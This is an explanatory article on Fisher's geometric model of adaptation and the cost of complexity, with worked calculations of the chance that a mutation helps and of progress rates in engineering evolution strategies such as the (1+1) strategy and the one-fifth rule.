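# Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity in adaptation

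## What the model is about and the terms it needs

Fisher's geometric model is a mathematical model of how organisms adapt through random mutation. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and one of the founders of population genetics, sketched it in 1930 in his book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. The model addresses how often a random change improves something that works only when many parts fit together, and how this depends on the number of parts. Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a step in a random direction. His description took up no more than a page, according to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014), and biologists made little use of the model until the 1990s.

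Fisher used "adaptation" to mean a fit in many respects at once. In a passage quoted in the reading notes *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), he warns against simple examples such as the giraffe's long neck, because most of the word's meaning lies in the number of separate features that have to match. He preferred the example of the vertebrate eye, which matches its task in far more than three ways. In *The Genetic Theory of Adaptation*, the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr distinguishes adaptation from natural selection. A selfish gene, for example, can spread through a population and shift its sex ratio without making any organism better suited to its surroundings. The model deals only with adaptation, the movement of a population towards the traits that best fit its environment.

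### The genetic vocabulary

A *trait* is a measurable feature of an organism, such as the length of a finch's beak. An organism's traits together make up its *phenotype*, and the genetic information it inherits is its *genotype*. A *mutation* is a heritable change. *Towards a standard model for teaching the process of biological evolution* (DuBose and Morran, 2026) gives the example of a finch whose beak is 8.5 mm long because of a mutation, while its parent's was 9 mm. The mutation could be anything from one altered letter of DNA to a large rearrangement of the genome, but only the change in the trait matters in the model.

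*Fitness* is an organism's expected success in leaving offspring. In DuBose and Morran's illustration, an individual with well-suited traits leaves five offspring and a less suited one leaves two, though luck can reverse this in any one generation. Geneticists usually need only to compare a mutant with the type it arose from, and they express the comparison as the *selection coefficient*, s. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) gives the existing type a fitness of 1 and the mutant a fitness of 1 + s, so a harmful mutation has a negative s. In a long-running experiment with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, some of the mutations that took over a population raised fitness by as much as 10%, an s of 0.1.

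*Stabilizing selection* favours a particular value of a trait over higher or lower values. If the seeds on an island suit a beak 10 mm long, birds with beaks of 9 mm or 11 mm leave fewer young. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* applies this assumption to the genetics of measurable human characteristics, using a space of n traits much like Fisher's.

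Populations also change through *genetic drift*, which is random change in the frequencies of gene variants, or alleles, from one generation to the next. Peter Buri demonstrated it in 1956 with fruit flies that carried two alleles for eye colour. According to lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013), he kept 105 populations of 16 flies each for 19 generations and counted the copies of one allele in every generation. Each population began with eight males, eight females and equal numbers of the two alleles. A figure published by Macmillan shows that allele frequencies diverged among the populations until some had lost one allele.

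That end state is *fixation*. *Structural Drift* defines it as the point at which every individual carries one allele and none of its variants. Each of Buri's populations had 16 flies, which carried 32 copies of the gene, and it reached fixation when all 32 were the same. New mutations rarely reach fixation. Nichol and colleagues note that in a simple model with a constant population of N individuals, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of doing so, or one in a thousand if N is 1,000. A helpful mutation has a better chance, but drift can still remove it while few individuals carry it. In a small population, drift can also fix a harmful mutation.

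The strength of drift depends on the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. This is usually well below the head count. *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size* attributes the gap to factors such as unequal sex ratios and uneven family sizes. It cites Holstein cattle, which number in the millions but have an effective size on the order of 100 because breeders rely on a few elite bulls. For French Holsteins, *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports an estimate of 96 for 2017, or 0.003% of the animals alive.

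The last term is *pleiotropy*, the effect of one mutation on several traits. For example, the lozenge mutation in fruit flies reduces the eyes, claws and antennae, and females that carry it also lack parts of their reproductive system. Pleiotropy makes the number of traits matter because a mutation may improve one trait while worsening another (Zhang, 2023), and the organism gets both effects or neither.

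### An organism as a point in trait space

The model gives each of n traits its own axis. An organism's trait values are then the coordinates of a point, and one point in the space, the *optimum*, is the combination of values with the highest fitness in the given environment. If the origin of the axes lies at the optimum, each coordinate zᵢ measures how far one trait is from its best value, and the organism's overall distance to the optimum is

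z = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²).

Fitness falls as z grows. A common choice is the bell-shaped function w = exp(−z²/2), which equals 1 at the optimum, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. Tenaillon says this function is used because it is simple and resembles those that geneticists already used for measurable traits. DuBose and Morran add a parameter for the width of the peak, and a narrower peak means stronger selection. An organism three units from the optimum has 61% of the maximum fitness if the width is 3, and 14% if the width is 1.5. The simpler formula uses units of distance in which the width is 1.

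Organisms with equal fitness lie at equal distances from the optimum. With two traits they form a circle, as in the diagram in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*. With three traits they form a sphere, and with more traits the equivalent of a sphere in n dimensions. A mutation is an arrow of length r that starts at the organism and points in a random direction. The mutation is beneficial if the arrow ends inside the sphere the organism lies on and harmful if it ends outside.

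A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the best beak for some finch is 9.6 mm long and 8.8 mm wide, that one millimetre counts as one unit of distance, and that a bird has a beak 9 mm long and 8 mm wide. It falls short by 0.6 mm in length and 0.8 mm in width, so z is exactly 1 and its fitness is 0.61. Here are three mutations of the same length, r = 0.5:

| Mutation | New distance z | New fitness w | Selection coefficient s |
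|---|---|---|---|
| Beak 0.5 mm longer | 0.81 | 0.72 | +0.19 |
| Beak 0.5 mm shorter | 1.36 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Beak 0.3 mm longer and 0.4 mm narrower | 1.24 | 0.47 | −0.23 |

The mutation that lengthens and narrows the beak brings its length closer to the best value but leaves the bird worse off, because the loss in width outweighs the gain. A mutation that improves one trait can spoil only one other if the organism has two traits, but forty-nine others if it has fifty. The effect of a mutation also depends on the organism's current traits. Half a millimetre of extra length helps this bird but would harm one whose beak is already 9.6 mm long. The geometry determines how many mutations help and by how much, so nobody has to specify either in advance. Tenaillon regards this as the model's main strength.

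The point can stand for one individual or for a whole population. Tenaillon notes that most work on new mutations assumes an asexual population in which mutations are so rare that its members are normally all alike. One point can then represent the whole population, which moves by an *adaptive walk*, a series of beneficial mutations that reach fixation one after another. DuBose and Morran instead simulate many individuals, each with its own point. For each offspring, the simulation picks a parent with probability proportional to the parent's fitness, then adds a small random change to every trait. The offspring become the next generation's parents.

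Another difference is that Fisher fixed the total length r of the step, whereas they draw the change in each trait separately from a normal distribution. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* points out that the total length of a mutation then grows with the number of traits if the typical change per trait stays the same. A typical change of 0.1 per trait makes a step of about 0.2 with four traits and about 1 with a hundred. Anyone comparing simple and complex organisms therefore has to specify whether the total length or the typical change per trait is held constant.

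### What n counts

Tenaillon defines *phenotypic complexity*, n, as the number of independent, evolvable traits that an organism exposes to natural selection in a given environment. It differs from the number of genes, cell types or body parts. A bird has two wings, but if every mutation that lengthens one lengthens the other equally, wing length adds only one dimension. An eye adds many dimensions, even though it is one organ. The axes need not be the traits a biologist would think to measure. Beak length and beak width tend to vary together, so overall size and the ratio of length to width might be a better pair of axes. Even then, independence is an idealization, and *Scaling pleiotropic effects with organismal complexity* uses the more careful term "quasi-independent" characters.

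The value of n depends partly on the environment, so the same species can have different values of n in different places. Sharp eyesight makes no difference to a fish in a dark cave, so the traits behind it don't count toward n there, though they would in a sunlit river.

All this makes n hard to observe and leaves the meaning of the results open to disagreement. Fisher read n as the complexity of the organism. The 2021 notes call this the bolder interpretation and offer a plainer one, in which n is the number of independent characters that matter for the adaptation in question. The plainer reading seems safer, because a theorem about n can be used to compare mice and bacteria only once someone has shown that selection acts on more independent traits in mice than in bacteria.

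### The assumptions

The standard model rests on four main assumptions:

- Mutations have no preferred direction, so a step is as likely to point one way as any other.
- Every mutation changes every trait, at least slightly, which geneticists call universal pleiotropy.
- There is one optimum, and it stays in place while the population adapts.
- All directions are equal (the model is *isotropic*): a given deviation costs the same fitness in any trait, and mutations change all traits by the same amount on average.

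These assumptions overlap. In the standard version, a step in a random direction has some component along every axis, so random direction implies universal pleiotropy. Universal pleiotropy is listed separately because it is the assumption biologists are most likely to doubt, and Zhang describes it as something theoreticians long took for granted. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane objected early on to Fisher's simplified picture of selection. Waxman and Welch (2005), in *Fisher's Microscope and Haldane's Ellipse*, answered him by letting the strength of selection differ from trait to trait. Work on a moving optimum drops the assumption that the best phenotype stays fixed.

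Two further simplifications get less attention. One is that a mutation shifts the phenotype by the same amount and in the same direction whatever other mutations the organism carries. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* lists this among the model's premises. The other is that each genotype produces a single phenotype, so the model cannot represent cases like the one Nichol and colleagues describe in *E. coli*, where fewer than 1% of genetically identical cells enter a dormant state in which they tolerate antibiotics.

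### The claims of 1930 and 2000

Fisher claimed in 1930 that smaller random changes are more likely to help an organism, and that a change of a given size is less likely to help when more traits have to be right together. He took this as support for the view that adaptation proceeds by very small steps, especially in complex organisms.

Seventy years later, attention had shifted from the chance that a mutation is beneficial to the speed of adaptation. *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* (Orr, 2000) calculated how fast fitness rises as a population approaches the optimum, and found that complexity slows adaptation considerably more than Fisher's analysis had suggested. For mutations of the same phenotypic size, the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits under selection. Other things being equal, an organism with ten times as many such traits would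 adapt at most a tenth as fast.

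## Fisher's 1930 argument that small changes are likelier to help

Fisher published *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* thirty years after biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Many geneticists of the time were *mutationists*, who thought mutation played the leading role in evolution. They believed that a new form appears in one jump and survives if it happens to find suitable surroundings. Fisher wanted to restore Darwin's account, in which selection builds adaptations gradually from small heritable differences. To do so, he had to show that mutation does not determine the direction of evolution, and that large mutations are unlikely to help an organism that has to fit its environment in many respects.

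Fisher used mutation rates to argue that mutation does not steer evolution. Any particular mutation turned up in at most about one fruit fly in 100,000. At that rate, mutation alone would need about 100,000 generations to change a species noticeably, while a selective advantage of 1% would do it in about 100. If the two acted in opposite directions, selection would easily outweigh mutation. A mutation that arose in one individual in 100,000 and carried a 1% disadvantage would settle at about one individual in 1,000.

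The known mutations also looked unpromising. In *Adaptation and Mutations*, a lecture to schoolteachers, Fisher (1934) said that geneticists had found about 300 mutations in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and that probably none would help a fly in the wild. Most of these deformed the wings or eyes, and a much larger number of other mutations killed the fly before it matured. Fisher had also been breeding hens with an extra toe. More than ten thousand species of birds have the same set of foot bones, apart from the ostrich and some of its relatives, which have lost toes. He argued that mutations like the one in his hens must have appeared in thousands of those species over some 50 million years, and that they had left no trace. This evidence shows that conspicuous mutations usually fail, but it does not rule out that a rare large success might matter. Fisher allowed that rarer and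 slighter mutations might supply the improvements.

An old objection to gradualism was that selection cannot act on a difference too small to notice. Fisher answered it in 1930 with an experiment on the sense of weight. A person comparing an object with a standard weight of 100 grams cannot feel a very small difference in a single trial, but over many trials the difference still changes how often they judge the object to be heavier. Survival is likewise a frequency, measured over many individuals. Fisher reasoned that if one extra millimetre of some organ affects survival, a tenth of a millimetre will usually have about a tenth of the effect.

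### The microscope

To explain why large changes fail, Fisher compared an organism to a microscope in focus. Suppose that each lens shifts or twists at random, and the glass changes in curvature, polish and transparency. Large changes will almost certainly blur the image. But if the changes are much smaller than the finest adjustment the maker or user would make on purpose, the chance that the image gets sharper is almost exactly one half.

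The figure of one half depends on the microscope being out of focus, as every real instrument is to some degree. Over distances much shorter than the error, the image gets steadily sharper in one direction and steadily worse in the opposite one, so nearly every tiny change that hurts has an equal and opposite change that helps. Large changes lose this symmetry because they can overshoot the best setting and because they disturb many parts that were nearly right. A change is large only relative to the error, so a coarse turn of the knob can improve a badly blurred image.

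The comparison is inexact because someone focusing a microscope turns only one knob, whereas Fisher's disturbance alters all the parts together.

### The chance of improvement with three traits

With three traits, Fisher could give the exact probability that a mutation is an improvement. The better phenotypes lie inside the sphere that is centred on the optimum, O, and passes through the organism's position, A. Fisher used the diameter of this sphere, d = 2z. Mutations of length r from A end on a second sphere, with radius r and centre A, and are equally likely to end anywhere on its surface. The probability of improvement is the fraction of this surface that lies inside the first sphere.

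Now draw a line from A to O, and let h be the distance that a mutation moves the organism forward along it. The remaining movement is sideways, and by Pythagoras its square is r² − h². The mutant's squared distance from the optimum is then

(z − h)² + (r² − h²) = z² − 2zh + r².

This is smaller than z² only if h is greater than r²/(2z), which is the same as r²/d. The mutants that meet the condition form a cap on the side of the second sphere that faces the optimum. The cap starts at h = r²/d and ends at h = r, so its height is r − r²/d. Archimedes proved that the area of a cap is proportional to its height, and the whole sphere has height 2r. The chance of improvement is therefore

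P = (r − r²/d) / (2r) = ½(1 − r/d).

The chance that a mutation helps falls linearly from one half, for vanishingly small mutations, to zero at r = d. A mutation longer than d leaves the sphere of better phenotypes whatever its direction. If r is a fifth of the distance to the optimum, then r/d is 0.1 and the chance is 0.45.

*Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* gives a different result, ½(1 − 3r/4d), because it compares volumes instead of surfaces. Its formula applies to mutations of every length up to r, spread evenly through a solid ball. The average length of these mutations is three quarters of r, and putting that average into Fisher's formula gives the volume formula exactly. Fisher fixed the length of the mutation, so his formula is the right one for his model. The difference is small for r = 0.2z, where the volume formula gives 0.4625 and Fisher's gives 0.45. At r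 = d, however, the volume formula still gives a one in eight chance that a mutation helps, although a mutation of exactly that length no longer can.

### The chance of improvement with many traits

Fisher pointed out that three traits are too few for any real organ, but most of the calculation is the same with more traits. The organism, the mutant and the optimum form a triangle, which lies in a plane regardless of the number of dimensions. A mutation therefore still helps only if it moves the organism forward by more than r²/(2z). The number of traits does affect how often a random step moves that far forward.

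With three traits, every value of h between −r and r is equally likely. Values near zero become more common as the number of traits grows, because a step of fixed length is spread over more directions. The squares of the step's n components add up to r², so their average is r²/n and a typical component is about r/√n in size. Only one of these components lies along the line to the optimum.

The exact shape of the distribution follows from a standard way of choosing a random direction. Draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and treat them as the coordinates of an arrow. This procedure favours no direction. If n is large, the arrow's length is close to √n, so shrinking or stretching it to length r multiplies every coordinate by about r/√n. The forward movement is therefore

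h ≈ (r/√n) · y,

where y is a standard normal number. The mutation helps if h exceeds r²/(2z), which means that y has to exceed

x = r√n / (2z).

This x is the *scaled mutation size*. The chance of improvement is

P ≈ 1 − Φ(x),

where Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. Fisher printed the curve without a derivation. The simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* show that the normal approximation is already very good with ten traits.

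Suppose again that r = 0.2z. A mutation then helps only if it moves the organism forward by more than 0.02z, however many traits the organism has.

| Number of traits n | Typical forward movement r/√n | Scaled size x | 1 − Φ(x) | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.115z | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.063z | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.020z | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.006z | 3.16 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

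The mutations in every row have the same length and start equally far from the optimum. With three traits, the typical forward movement is almost six times the distance required for a mutation to help, so the chance of helping stays close to one half. With a hundred traits, the typical movement equals the required distance. With a thousand, a mutation must move forward more than three times the typical distance to help, and only about one in 1,300 does.

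### Why useful steps shrink as traits are added

When n is large, nearly all of a random step is sideways. A sideways step of length r increases the distance to the optimum from z to √(z² + r²), or by about r²/(2z). A sideways step of 0.2z, for example, adds 2% to the distance. The forward part of the step must exceed this increase for the mutation to be beneficial, which explains the requirement r²/(2z).

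The loss from sideways movement grows with the square of r, while the typical forward movement, r/√n, grows only in proportion to r. Small steps therefore lose little, and large ones usually lose more than they gain. The two are equal when r = 2z/√n. Fisher wrote this length as d/√n and treated it as a standard mutation size. A mutation of this size has x = 1 and helps about one time in six, whatever the number of traits. An organism with a hundred times as many traits thus needs mutations a tenth as long to keep the same chance of improvement. The standard size is also proportional to z, so a well-adapted organism needs smaller mutations for the same chance than a badly adapted one with the same number of traits.

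Fisher illustrated the point by imagining two kinds of selection, one that accumulates every change for the better and one that accumulates every change for the worse, and asking how much faster the second would proceed. The last column below lists his ratios, next to the chance of improvement and the step length for an organism with a hundred traits.

| Scaled size x | Step length r if n = 100 | Chance of improvement | Speed of harm relative to benefit |
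|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02z | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.1z | 0.31 | over 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.2z | 0.16 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.4z | 0.023 | 236 |
| 3 | 0.6z | 0.001 | 7,852 |

Fisher's ratios are higher than the plain odds against improvement because they also weight each change by how far it moves the organism towards or away from the optimum. At x = 1, the odds are only about 5 to 1, but the ratio is 13. Harmful mutations of a given length are more common than helpful ones and, on average, move the organism further from the optimum than helpful ones move it closer.

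How small a useful mutation has to be in millimetres or grams depends on how close real organisms are to their optimum. Fisher thought they were very close, partly because fruit flies with one normal copy of a gene and one harmful recessive copy look almost identical to each other, although geneticists knew of thousands of such harmful genes. He concluded that even moderate success requires this degree of likeness, and that changes with a reasonable chance of helping must be even smaller than the differences between these flies. The inference is indirect because it relies on his own theory that selection had gradually made the normal genes dominant, so that one copy is enough to produce a nearly normal fly.

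### Changes in the environment

Fisher remarked that the point A could represent the environment as easily as the organism. Only the organism's position relative to the optimum matters, so moving the optimum has the same effect as moving the organism equally far in the opposite direction. The formulas therefore also give the chance that a random change in the environment leaves an organism better suited to it. A very slight change is almost as likely to help as to hurt. For an organism with a hundred traits, a shift of 0.2z in the optimum helps about 16% of the time.

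Selection tends to remove a harmful mutation, which affects the individual that carries it and that individual's descendants. A harmful change in the environment affects the whole population, and selection cannot remove it, so the population has to adapt again. A shift of 0.2z increases the distance to the optimum by about 2% on average. If the population did not adapt at all, fifty independent shifts of that length would leave it about 70% further from the optimum than it began.

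Fisher concluded from this that the environment of most species is constantly deteriorating. Changes in climate may suit a few organisms but will harm more, for the same reason that most mutations are harmful. He thought the evolution of competitors and enemies probably mattered even more. Natural selection can therefore keep improving a species without making it better adapted overall. The argument depends on the changes being random with respect to what the species needs, which is easier to accept for climate than for a parasite evolving to exploit that species.

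### From the chance of helping to the size of adaptive steps

*Micromutationism* is the view that adaptation consists of many mutations of very small effect. Early evolutionists already held it, as Orr notes in his history of the subject, and Fisher gave it mathematical support. According to Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, the founders of the modern synthesis, which joined Mendelian genetics to natural selection, repeatedly cited Fisher's argument. Tenaillon writes that the argument also convinced scientists that beneficial mutations were too slight for experiments to analyse, so geneticists who worked on measurable traits rarely studied them individually. *The inclusive fitness controversy* traces the same commitment in the work of W. D. Hamilton, who called himself a Darwinian gradualist and whose theory of social evolution explains how helping relatives can spread.

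The geometry supports a weaker claim than this, because it gives only the chance that a mutation of a given length will help. As Nichol and colleagues point out, Fisher did not discuss how often mutations of each length occur. If nearly all mutations were large, most of the helpful ones could be large too, even though a large mutation is less likely to help than a small one.

A mutation that is likelier to help may also achieve less when it does. In an organism with a hundred traits, mutations of length 0.02z help 46% of the time, and mutations ten times as long help 16% of the time. But a helpful short mutation reduces the distance to the optimum by about 0.15% on average, and a helpful long one by about 1%. If every helpful mutation spread, and both lengths were equally common, the long ones would contribute more than twice as much progress. Fisher's ratios of harm to benefit compare good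 and bad mutations of the same length, so they don't show which length contributes more.

Not every helpful mutation spreads, because drift removes many of them while they are rare, especially those with small advantages. Later in the same book, Fisher calculated that a mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a one in fifty chance of establishing itself, but he did not include that result in his geometric argument.

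## How engineers derived the same geometry for random search

Fisher's formula gives the chance that a step of a given length helps. An engineer who improves a design by trial and error also needs to know which length brings the fastest progress. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel faced this problem in the 1960s as students at the Technical University of Berlin, where they were looking for good aerodynamic shapes. They had no formula relating shape to drag, so for each trial they had to change a real object in a wind tunnel and measure its drag again.

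Their test case in the summer of 1964 was a plate of six strips with flexible joints along the long edges. Each of the five joints had 51 positions, 2° apart, which allowed 345,025,251 different shapes, according to Rechenberg (2000). The plate started as an irregular zigzag, and the aim was to find the shape with the least drag. The experimenters already knew that this was a flat plate, so they could tell at once whether a search method worked. Adjusting one joint at a time failed, and so did estimating the direction of steepest improvement, because both methods got stuck at an S-shaped fold. Rechenberg then suggested making small random changes and keeping only those that reduced the drag, and this flattened the plate. Because the plate had only five joints, the experiment provides little evidence about how the effort grows with the number of variables.

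Schwefel later used the same method to maximize the thrust of a jet nozzle for a mixture of liquid and gas. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* explains that no simulation of the flow existed, so he built the nozzles from conical pieces and tested them. His random changes could also duplicate or delete pieces, so the number of dimensions varied during the search.

### Schwefel's thesis and the question of Fisher's influence

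Schwefel analysed the method mathematically in his diploma thesis of March 1965, which *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarizes. His adviser, Rudolf Wille, had asked whether random search beat classical methods when there were many variables, how noisy measurements affected it, and whether any theory justified its mixture of large, medium and small steps.

For the first question, Schwefel compared random search with a gradient method, which tests each of n variables separately to find the steepest direction and then takes one step of length s. This requires n + 1 measurements, so the method advances s/(n + 1) per measurement, or 0.333s with two variables. Random search changed each variable by +s, −s or nothing, with equal probability, and advanced 0.342s per measurement. Its small lead grows with n because it needs only one measurement to test a change to all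 the variables. On an even slope with a hundred variables, a random trial gains about a third of s on average, while the gradient method gains s/101 per measurement.

The comparison favours random search because it limits the gradient method to short steps and leaves out curvature. Sideways movement does no harm on an even slope. When Schwefel turned to curved surfaces, random search with fixed steps slowed near the optimum and then stopped short of it. One simulation of a curved ridge ran for 100 hours on a Zuse Z23 computer and tried 1.3 million mutations. Schwefel concluded that the search needed steps of variable length, and he proposed drawing them from a normal distribution.

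Wille's question about step sizes is close to Fisher's about mutations, but the two students probably worked out their answer independently. *A Time Travel* goes through the thesis calculation by calculation without mentioning Fisher. Schwefel worked out the case of a single round peak for only two and three variables, with steps on a grid, and he took the normal distribution from the theory of measurement errors. Someone who knew Fisher's curve for many traits would be unlikely to have started there. When Schwefel cited Fisher in the 1970s, he cited *The Design of Experiments*, a textbook on planning trials. One of the students may still have heard of the geometric argument.

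Biologists later adopted some of the engineers' ideas. In *Dynamical Models in Quantitative Genetics*, Buerger (1984) used a model of selection along a ridge from Rechenberg (1973) and credited the biologist Günter Wagner as the first to combine Rechenberg's theory with a standard model of evolving traits.

### The (1+1) strategy and its progress rate

*Evolution strategies* are search methods that change a design at random and select the better results. The simplest is the (1+1) strategy, in which one parent and one offspring compete for a single place:

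1. Choose a starting design, described by n numbers, and a step size σ.
2. Draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, multiply each by σ, and add them to the parent's n numbers. The result is the offspring.
3. Measure the quality of the offspring.
4. Keep the offspring as the new parent if it is at least as good as the old one. Otherwise keep the old parent.
5. Adjust σ if necessary and return to step 2.

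The *sphere model* assumes that quality depends only on the distance R between the design and the optimum. This is Fisher's model with R in place of z. If n is large, the n random changes add up to a step of length close to r = σ√n, and Fisher's scaled mutation size becomes

x = r√n / (2z) = σn / (2R).

Engineers use the normalized step size σ* = σn/R, so x = σ*/2. A trial therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Φ(σ*/2), which is Fisher's formula in different notation.

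The *progress rate* φ is the expected reduction in R per generation, with a rejected offspring counting as zero. (The small letter φ has no connection with the cumulative distribution Φ.) As in Fisher's model, the net gain from a step is its forward movement, here σy with y a standard normal number, minus the sideways loss of r²/(2R). Multiplied by n/R, this becomes

σ*y − σ*²/2,

which is positive when y is greater than σ*/2. Averaging the gain over all the successful values of y, and counting the rest as zero, gives the normalized progress rate φ* = φn/R:

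φ* = (σ*/√(2π)) exp(−σ*²/8) − (σ*²/2)(1 − Φ(σ*/2)).

The first term is the forward movement from successful trials, and the second is the loss from sideways movement in those trials. Each failed trial uses a measurement but does not move the design.

| Normalized step σ* | Fisher's x | Chance of success | Progress φ* | Trials to halve R if n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.070 | 990 |
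| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.198 | 350 |
| 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.202 | 340 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.167 | 420 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 30,000 |

The last column assumes that σ shrinks in proportion to R, so that σ* stays constant. Progress peaks at 0.202, when σ* is about 1.22 and about 27% of trials succeed. Very short steps succeed more often but gain so little that they take almost three times as long. Steps several times longer than the best ones are even worse, because almost all of them fail.

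### The one-fifth rule

An engineer doesn't know the distance R to the optimum, so they can't calculate the best σ directly. They can judge σ from the success rate instead, because on the sphere that rate depends only on σn/R. If nearly half the trials succeed, the steps are too short for the current distance, and if almost none succeed, they are too long.

To turn this into a rule, Rechenberg also considered a second shape of problem, the *corridor model*. Quality rises steadily along one axis, while each of the other n − 1 variables has to stay within a distance b of the centre line. A step fails if it goes backwards or crosses a wall in any of those variables. For steps much shorter than the width of the corridor, the chance of crossing a wall in any one variable is σ/(b√(2π)), averaged over positions in the corridor. A forward step gains σ/√(2π) on average when backward steps count as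 zero, so the progress rate is

φ = (σ/√(2π)) · (1 − σ/(b√(2π)))ⁿ⁻¹.

Longer steps gain more if they stay inside the corridor, but they are more likely to cross one of the n − 1 pairs of walls. Progress is fastest when σ = b√(2π)/n, which gives each variable a 1/n chance of crossing a wall. The chance that none of them does is close to 1/e, or 37%, when n is large. Since half of all steps go backwards, about 18% succeed. The progress rate along the corridor is b/(en), so it is also inversely proportional to the number of variables, even though only one of them needs to improve.

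Progress is thus fastest when about 27% of trials succeed on the sphere and 18% in the corridor, and Rechenberg chose one fifth as a round figure between them. The engineer lengthens the steps if more than a fifth of recent trials have succeeded and shortens them if fewer have. Schwefel's version counts the successes in the last 10n trials and divides or multiplies σ by 0.85 accordingly. The exact figure matters little, because at a success rate of one fifth, progress is still 93% of its maximum on the sphere and over 99% in a corridor with many variables.

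Rechenberg called the range of useful step sizes the "evolution window". On the sphere, progress stays above half its maximum while σ* lies between about 0.3 and 2.8, a ninefold range. A search with a fixed step soon leaves this window. If σ is ideal at the start, the success rate has fallen to 0.7% by the time the distance to the optimum has shrunk to a quarter, and φ* has dropped from 0.202 to about 0.012. This explains the slowdown near the optimum that Schwefel had found in 1965. The complete halt in his calculations came from the grid, which had no step small enough to help.

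The rule can also fail on a sharp ridge, where fewer than a fifth of the trials may succeed however short the steps are. The rule then shortens the steps until the search practically stops. Similarly, in Buerger's biological version of the corridor, a population cannot climb if its members differ too much in a trait that has to stay near the centre line.

### What each added dimension costs

At the best step size, each trial on the sphere reduces the distance by a fraction 0.202/n on average. Halving it therefore takes

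n · ln 2 / 0.202 ≈ 3.4n trials.

Halving the distance to the optimum takes about 34 trials with ten variables, 340 with a hundred, and 3,400 with a thousand. Reaching a thousandth of the original distance takes about 34n trials, where n is the number of variables. The number of trials is proportional to n, provided that the steps shrink as variables are added. If R is the current distance to the optimum, the best step length is 1.22R/√n, which is 0.39R with ten variables and 0.039R with a thousand.

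The number of trials needed rises much faster with the number of variables if the steps keep the same length. A step of 0.2R is reasonable for a hundred variables, giving 82% of the maximum progress. For a thousand variables it is far too long, and halving the distance would take about half a million trials, even if the engineer shortened the steps as the design approached the optimum. Orr calculated in 2000 that biological populations also need more than 3.4n trials, because drift removes most slightly helpful mutations, whereas the engineer keeps every improvement.

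A counting argument gives a lower limit to compare with the 3.4n trials. Suppose the optimum could be anywhere in a ball of radius R around the current design. A ball of half that radius has only 1/2ⁿ of the volume, so halving the distance means picking out one case from at least 2ⁿ. If each trial reveals only whether the new design is better or worse, it can at best halve the number of remaining cases, so no method that relies on such answers can reliably halve the distance in fewer than about n trials. The (1+1) strategy comes within a factor of 3.4 of this limit, even though it stores only its current design and step size.

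This gives some support to the thesis of Rechenberg's book that evolution's strategy is as good as an ingenious mathematical method. He objected to the popular contrast between the economical engineer and wasteful nature. The support extends only to methods that use measurements just to rank designs. A method that uses the measured values themselves can do better on a perfect sphere, where about n + 1 precise measurements are enough to find the direction of the optimum and a few more along that line are enough to locate it. Noise or an irregular surface removes much of this advantage.

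### Why averaging several parents helps

Hans-Georg Beyer extended the theory to populations in the 1990s. In a (1,λ) strategy, one parent produces λ offspring, the best of them becomes the next parent, and the old parent always goes. Discarding it helps with noisy measurements, because a design that owes its place to one lucky reading cannot keep it for long. If n is much larger than λ, the progress rate on the sphere is

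φ* = c₁,λ σ* − σ*²/2.

The coefficient c₁,λ is the average value of the largest of λ standard normal numbers, which is 1.54 for ten offspring and 2.51 for a hundred. The second term is again the loss from sideways movement, which now applies in full because the strategy accepts the best offspring even if it is worse than the parent. If σ* exceeds twice the coefficient, the search moves away from the optimum.

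The greatest possible progress is c₁,λ²/2, which is 1.18 per generation with ten offspring and 3.14 with a hundred. Ten times as many trials give less than three times as much progress. The extra offspring mainly make it more likely that one has moved unusually far forward, but the largest of a hundred draws from a normal distribution is not much larger than the largest of ten. All the offspring still have nearly the same sideways error.

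The (μ/μ,λ) strategy reduces this error. It selects the μ best of the λ offspring and averages their values, variable by variable, to form the next parent. Beyer's formula becomes

φ* = c_μ/μ,λ σ* − σ*²/(2μ),

where the coefficient is now the average of the μ largest among λ standard normal numbers. It is somewhat smaller than before, since the second-best and third-best offspring have moved forward less than the best one. But the sideways loss falls to 1/μ of its former size.

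This happens because selection favours offspring that have moved towards the optimum, so their forward components tend to have the same sign and survive the averaging. Selection does not favour any particular sideways direction. One offspring may have moved a variable too far up while another moved it too far down, and the average lies between them. In many dimensions, independent sideways steps are almost at right angles to one another, so averaging μ of them leaves a step with only 1/μ of the squared length. Beyer called this effect "genetic repair". On this account, recombination helps by keeping what the successful parents have in common, and it need not combine different good parts from different parents.

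Since the sideways loss is smaller, the steps can be longer. The following figures are for the best step size in each case, again with many more variables than offspring.

| Strategy | Progress φ* per generation | Progress φ* per trial |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1) | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| (1,10) | 1.18 | 0.118 |
| (3/3,10) | 1.70 | 0.170 |
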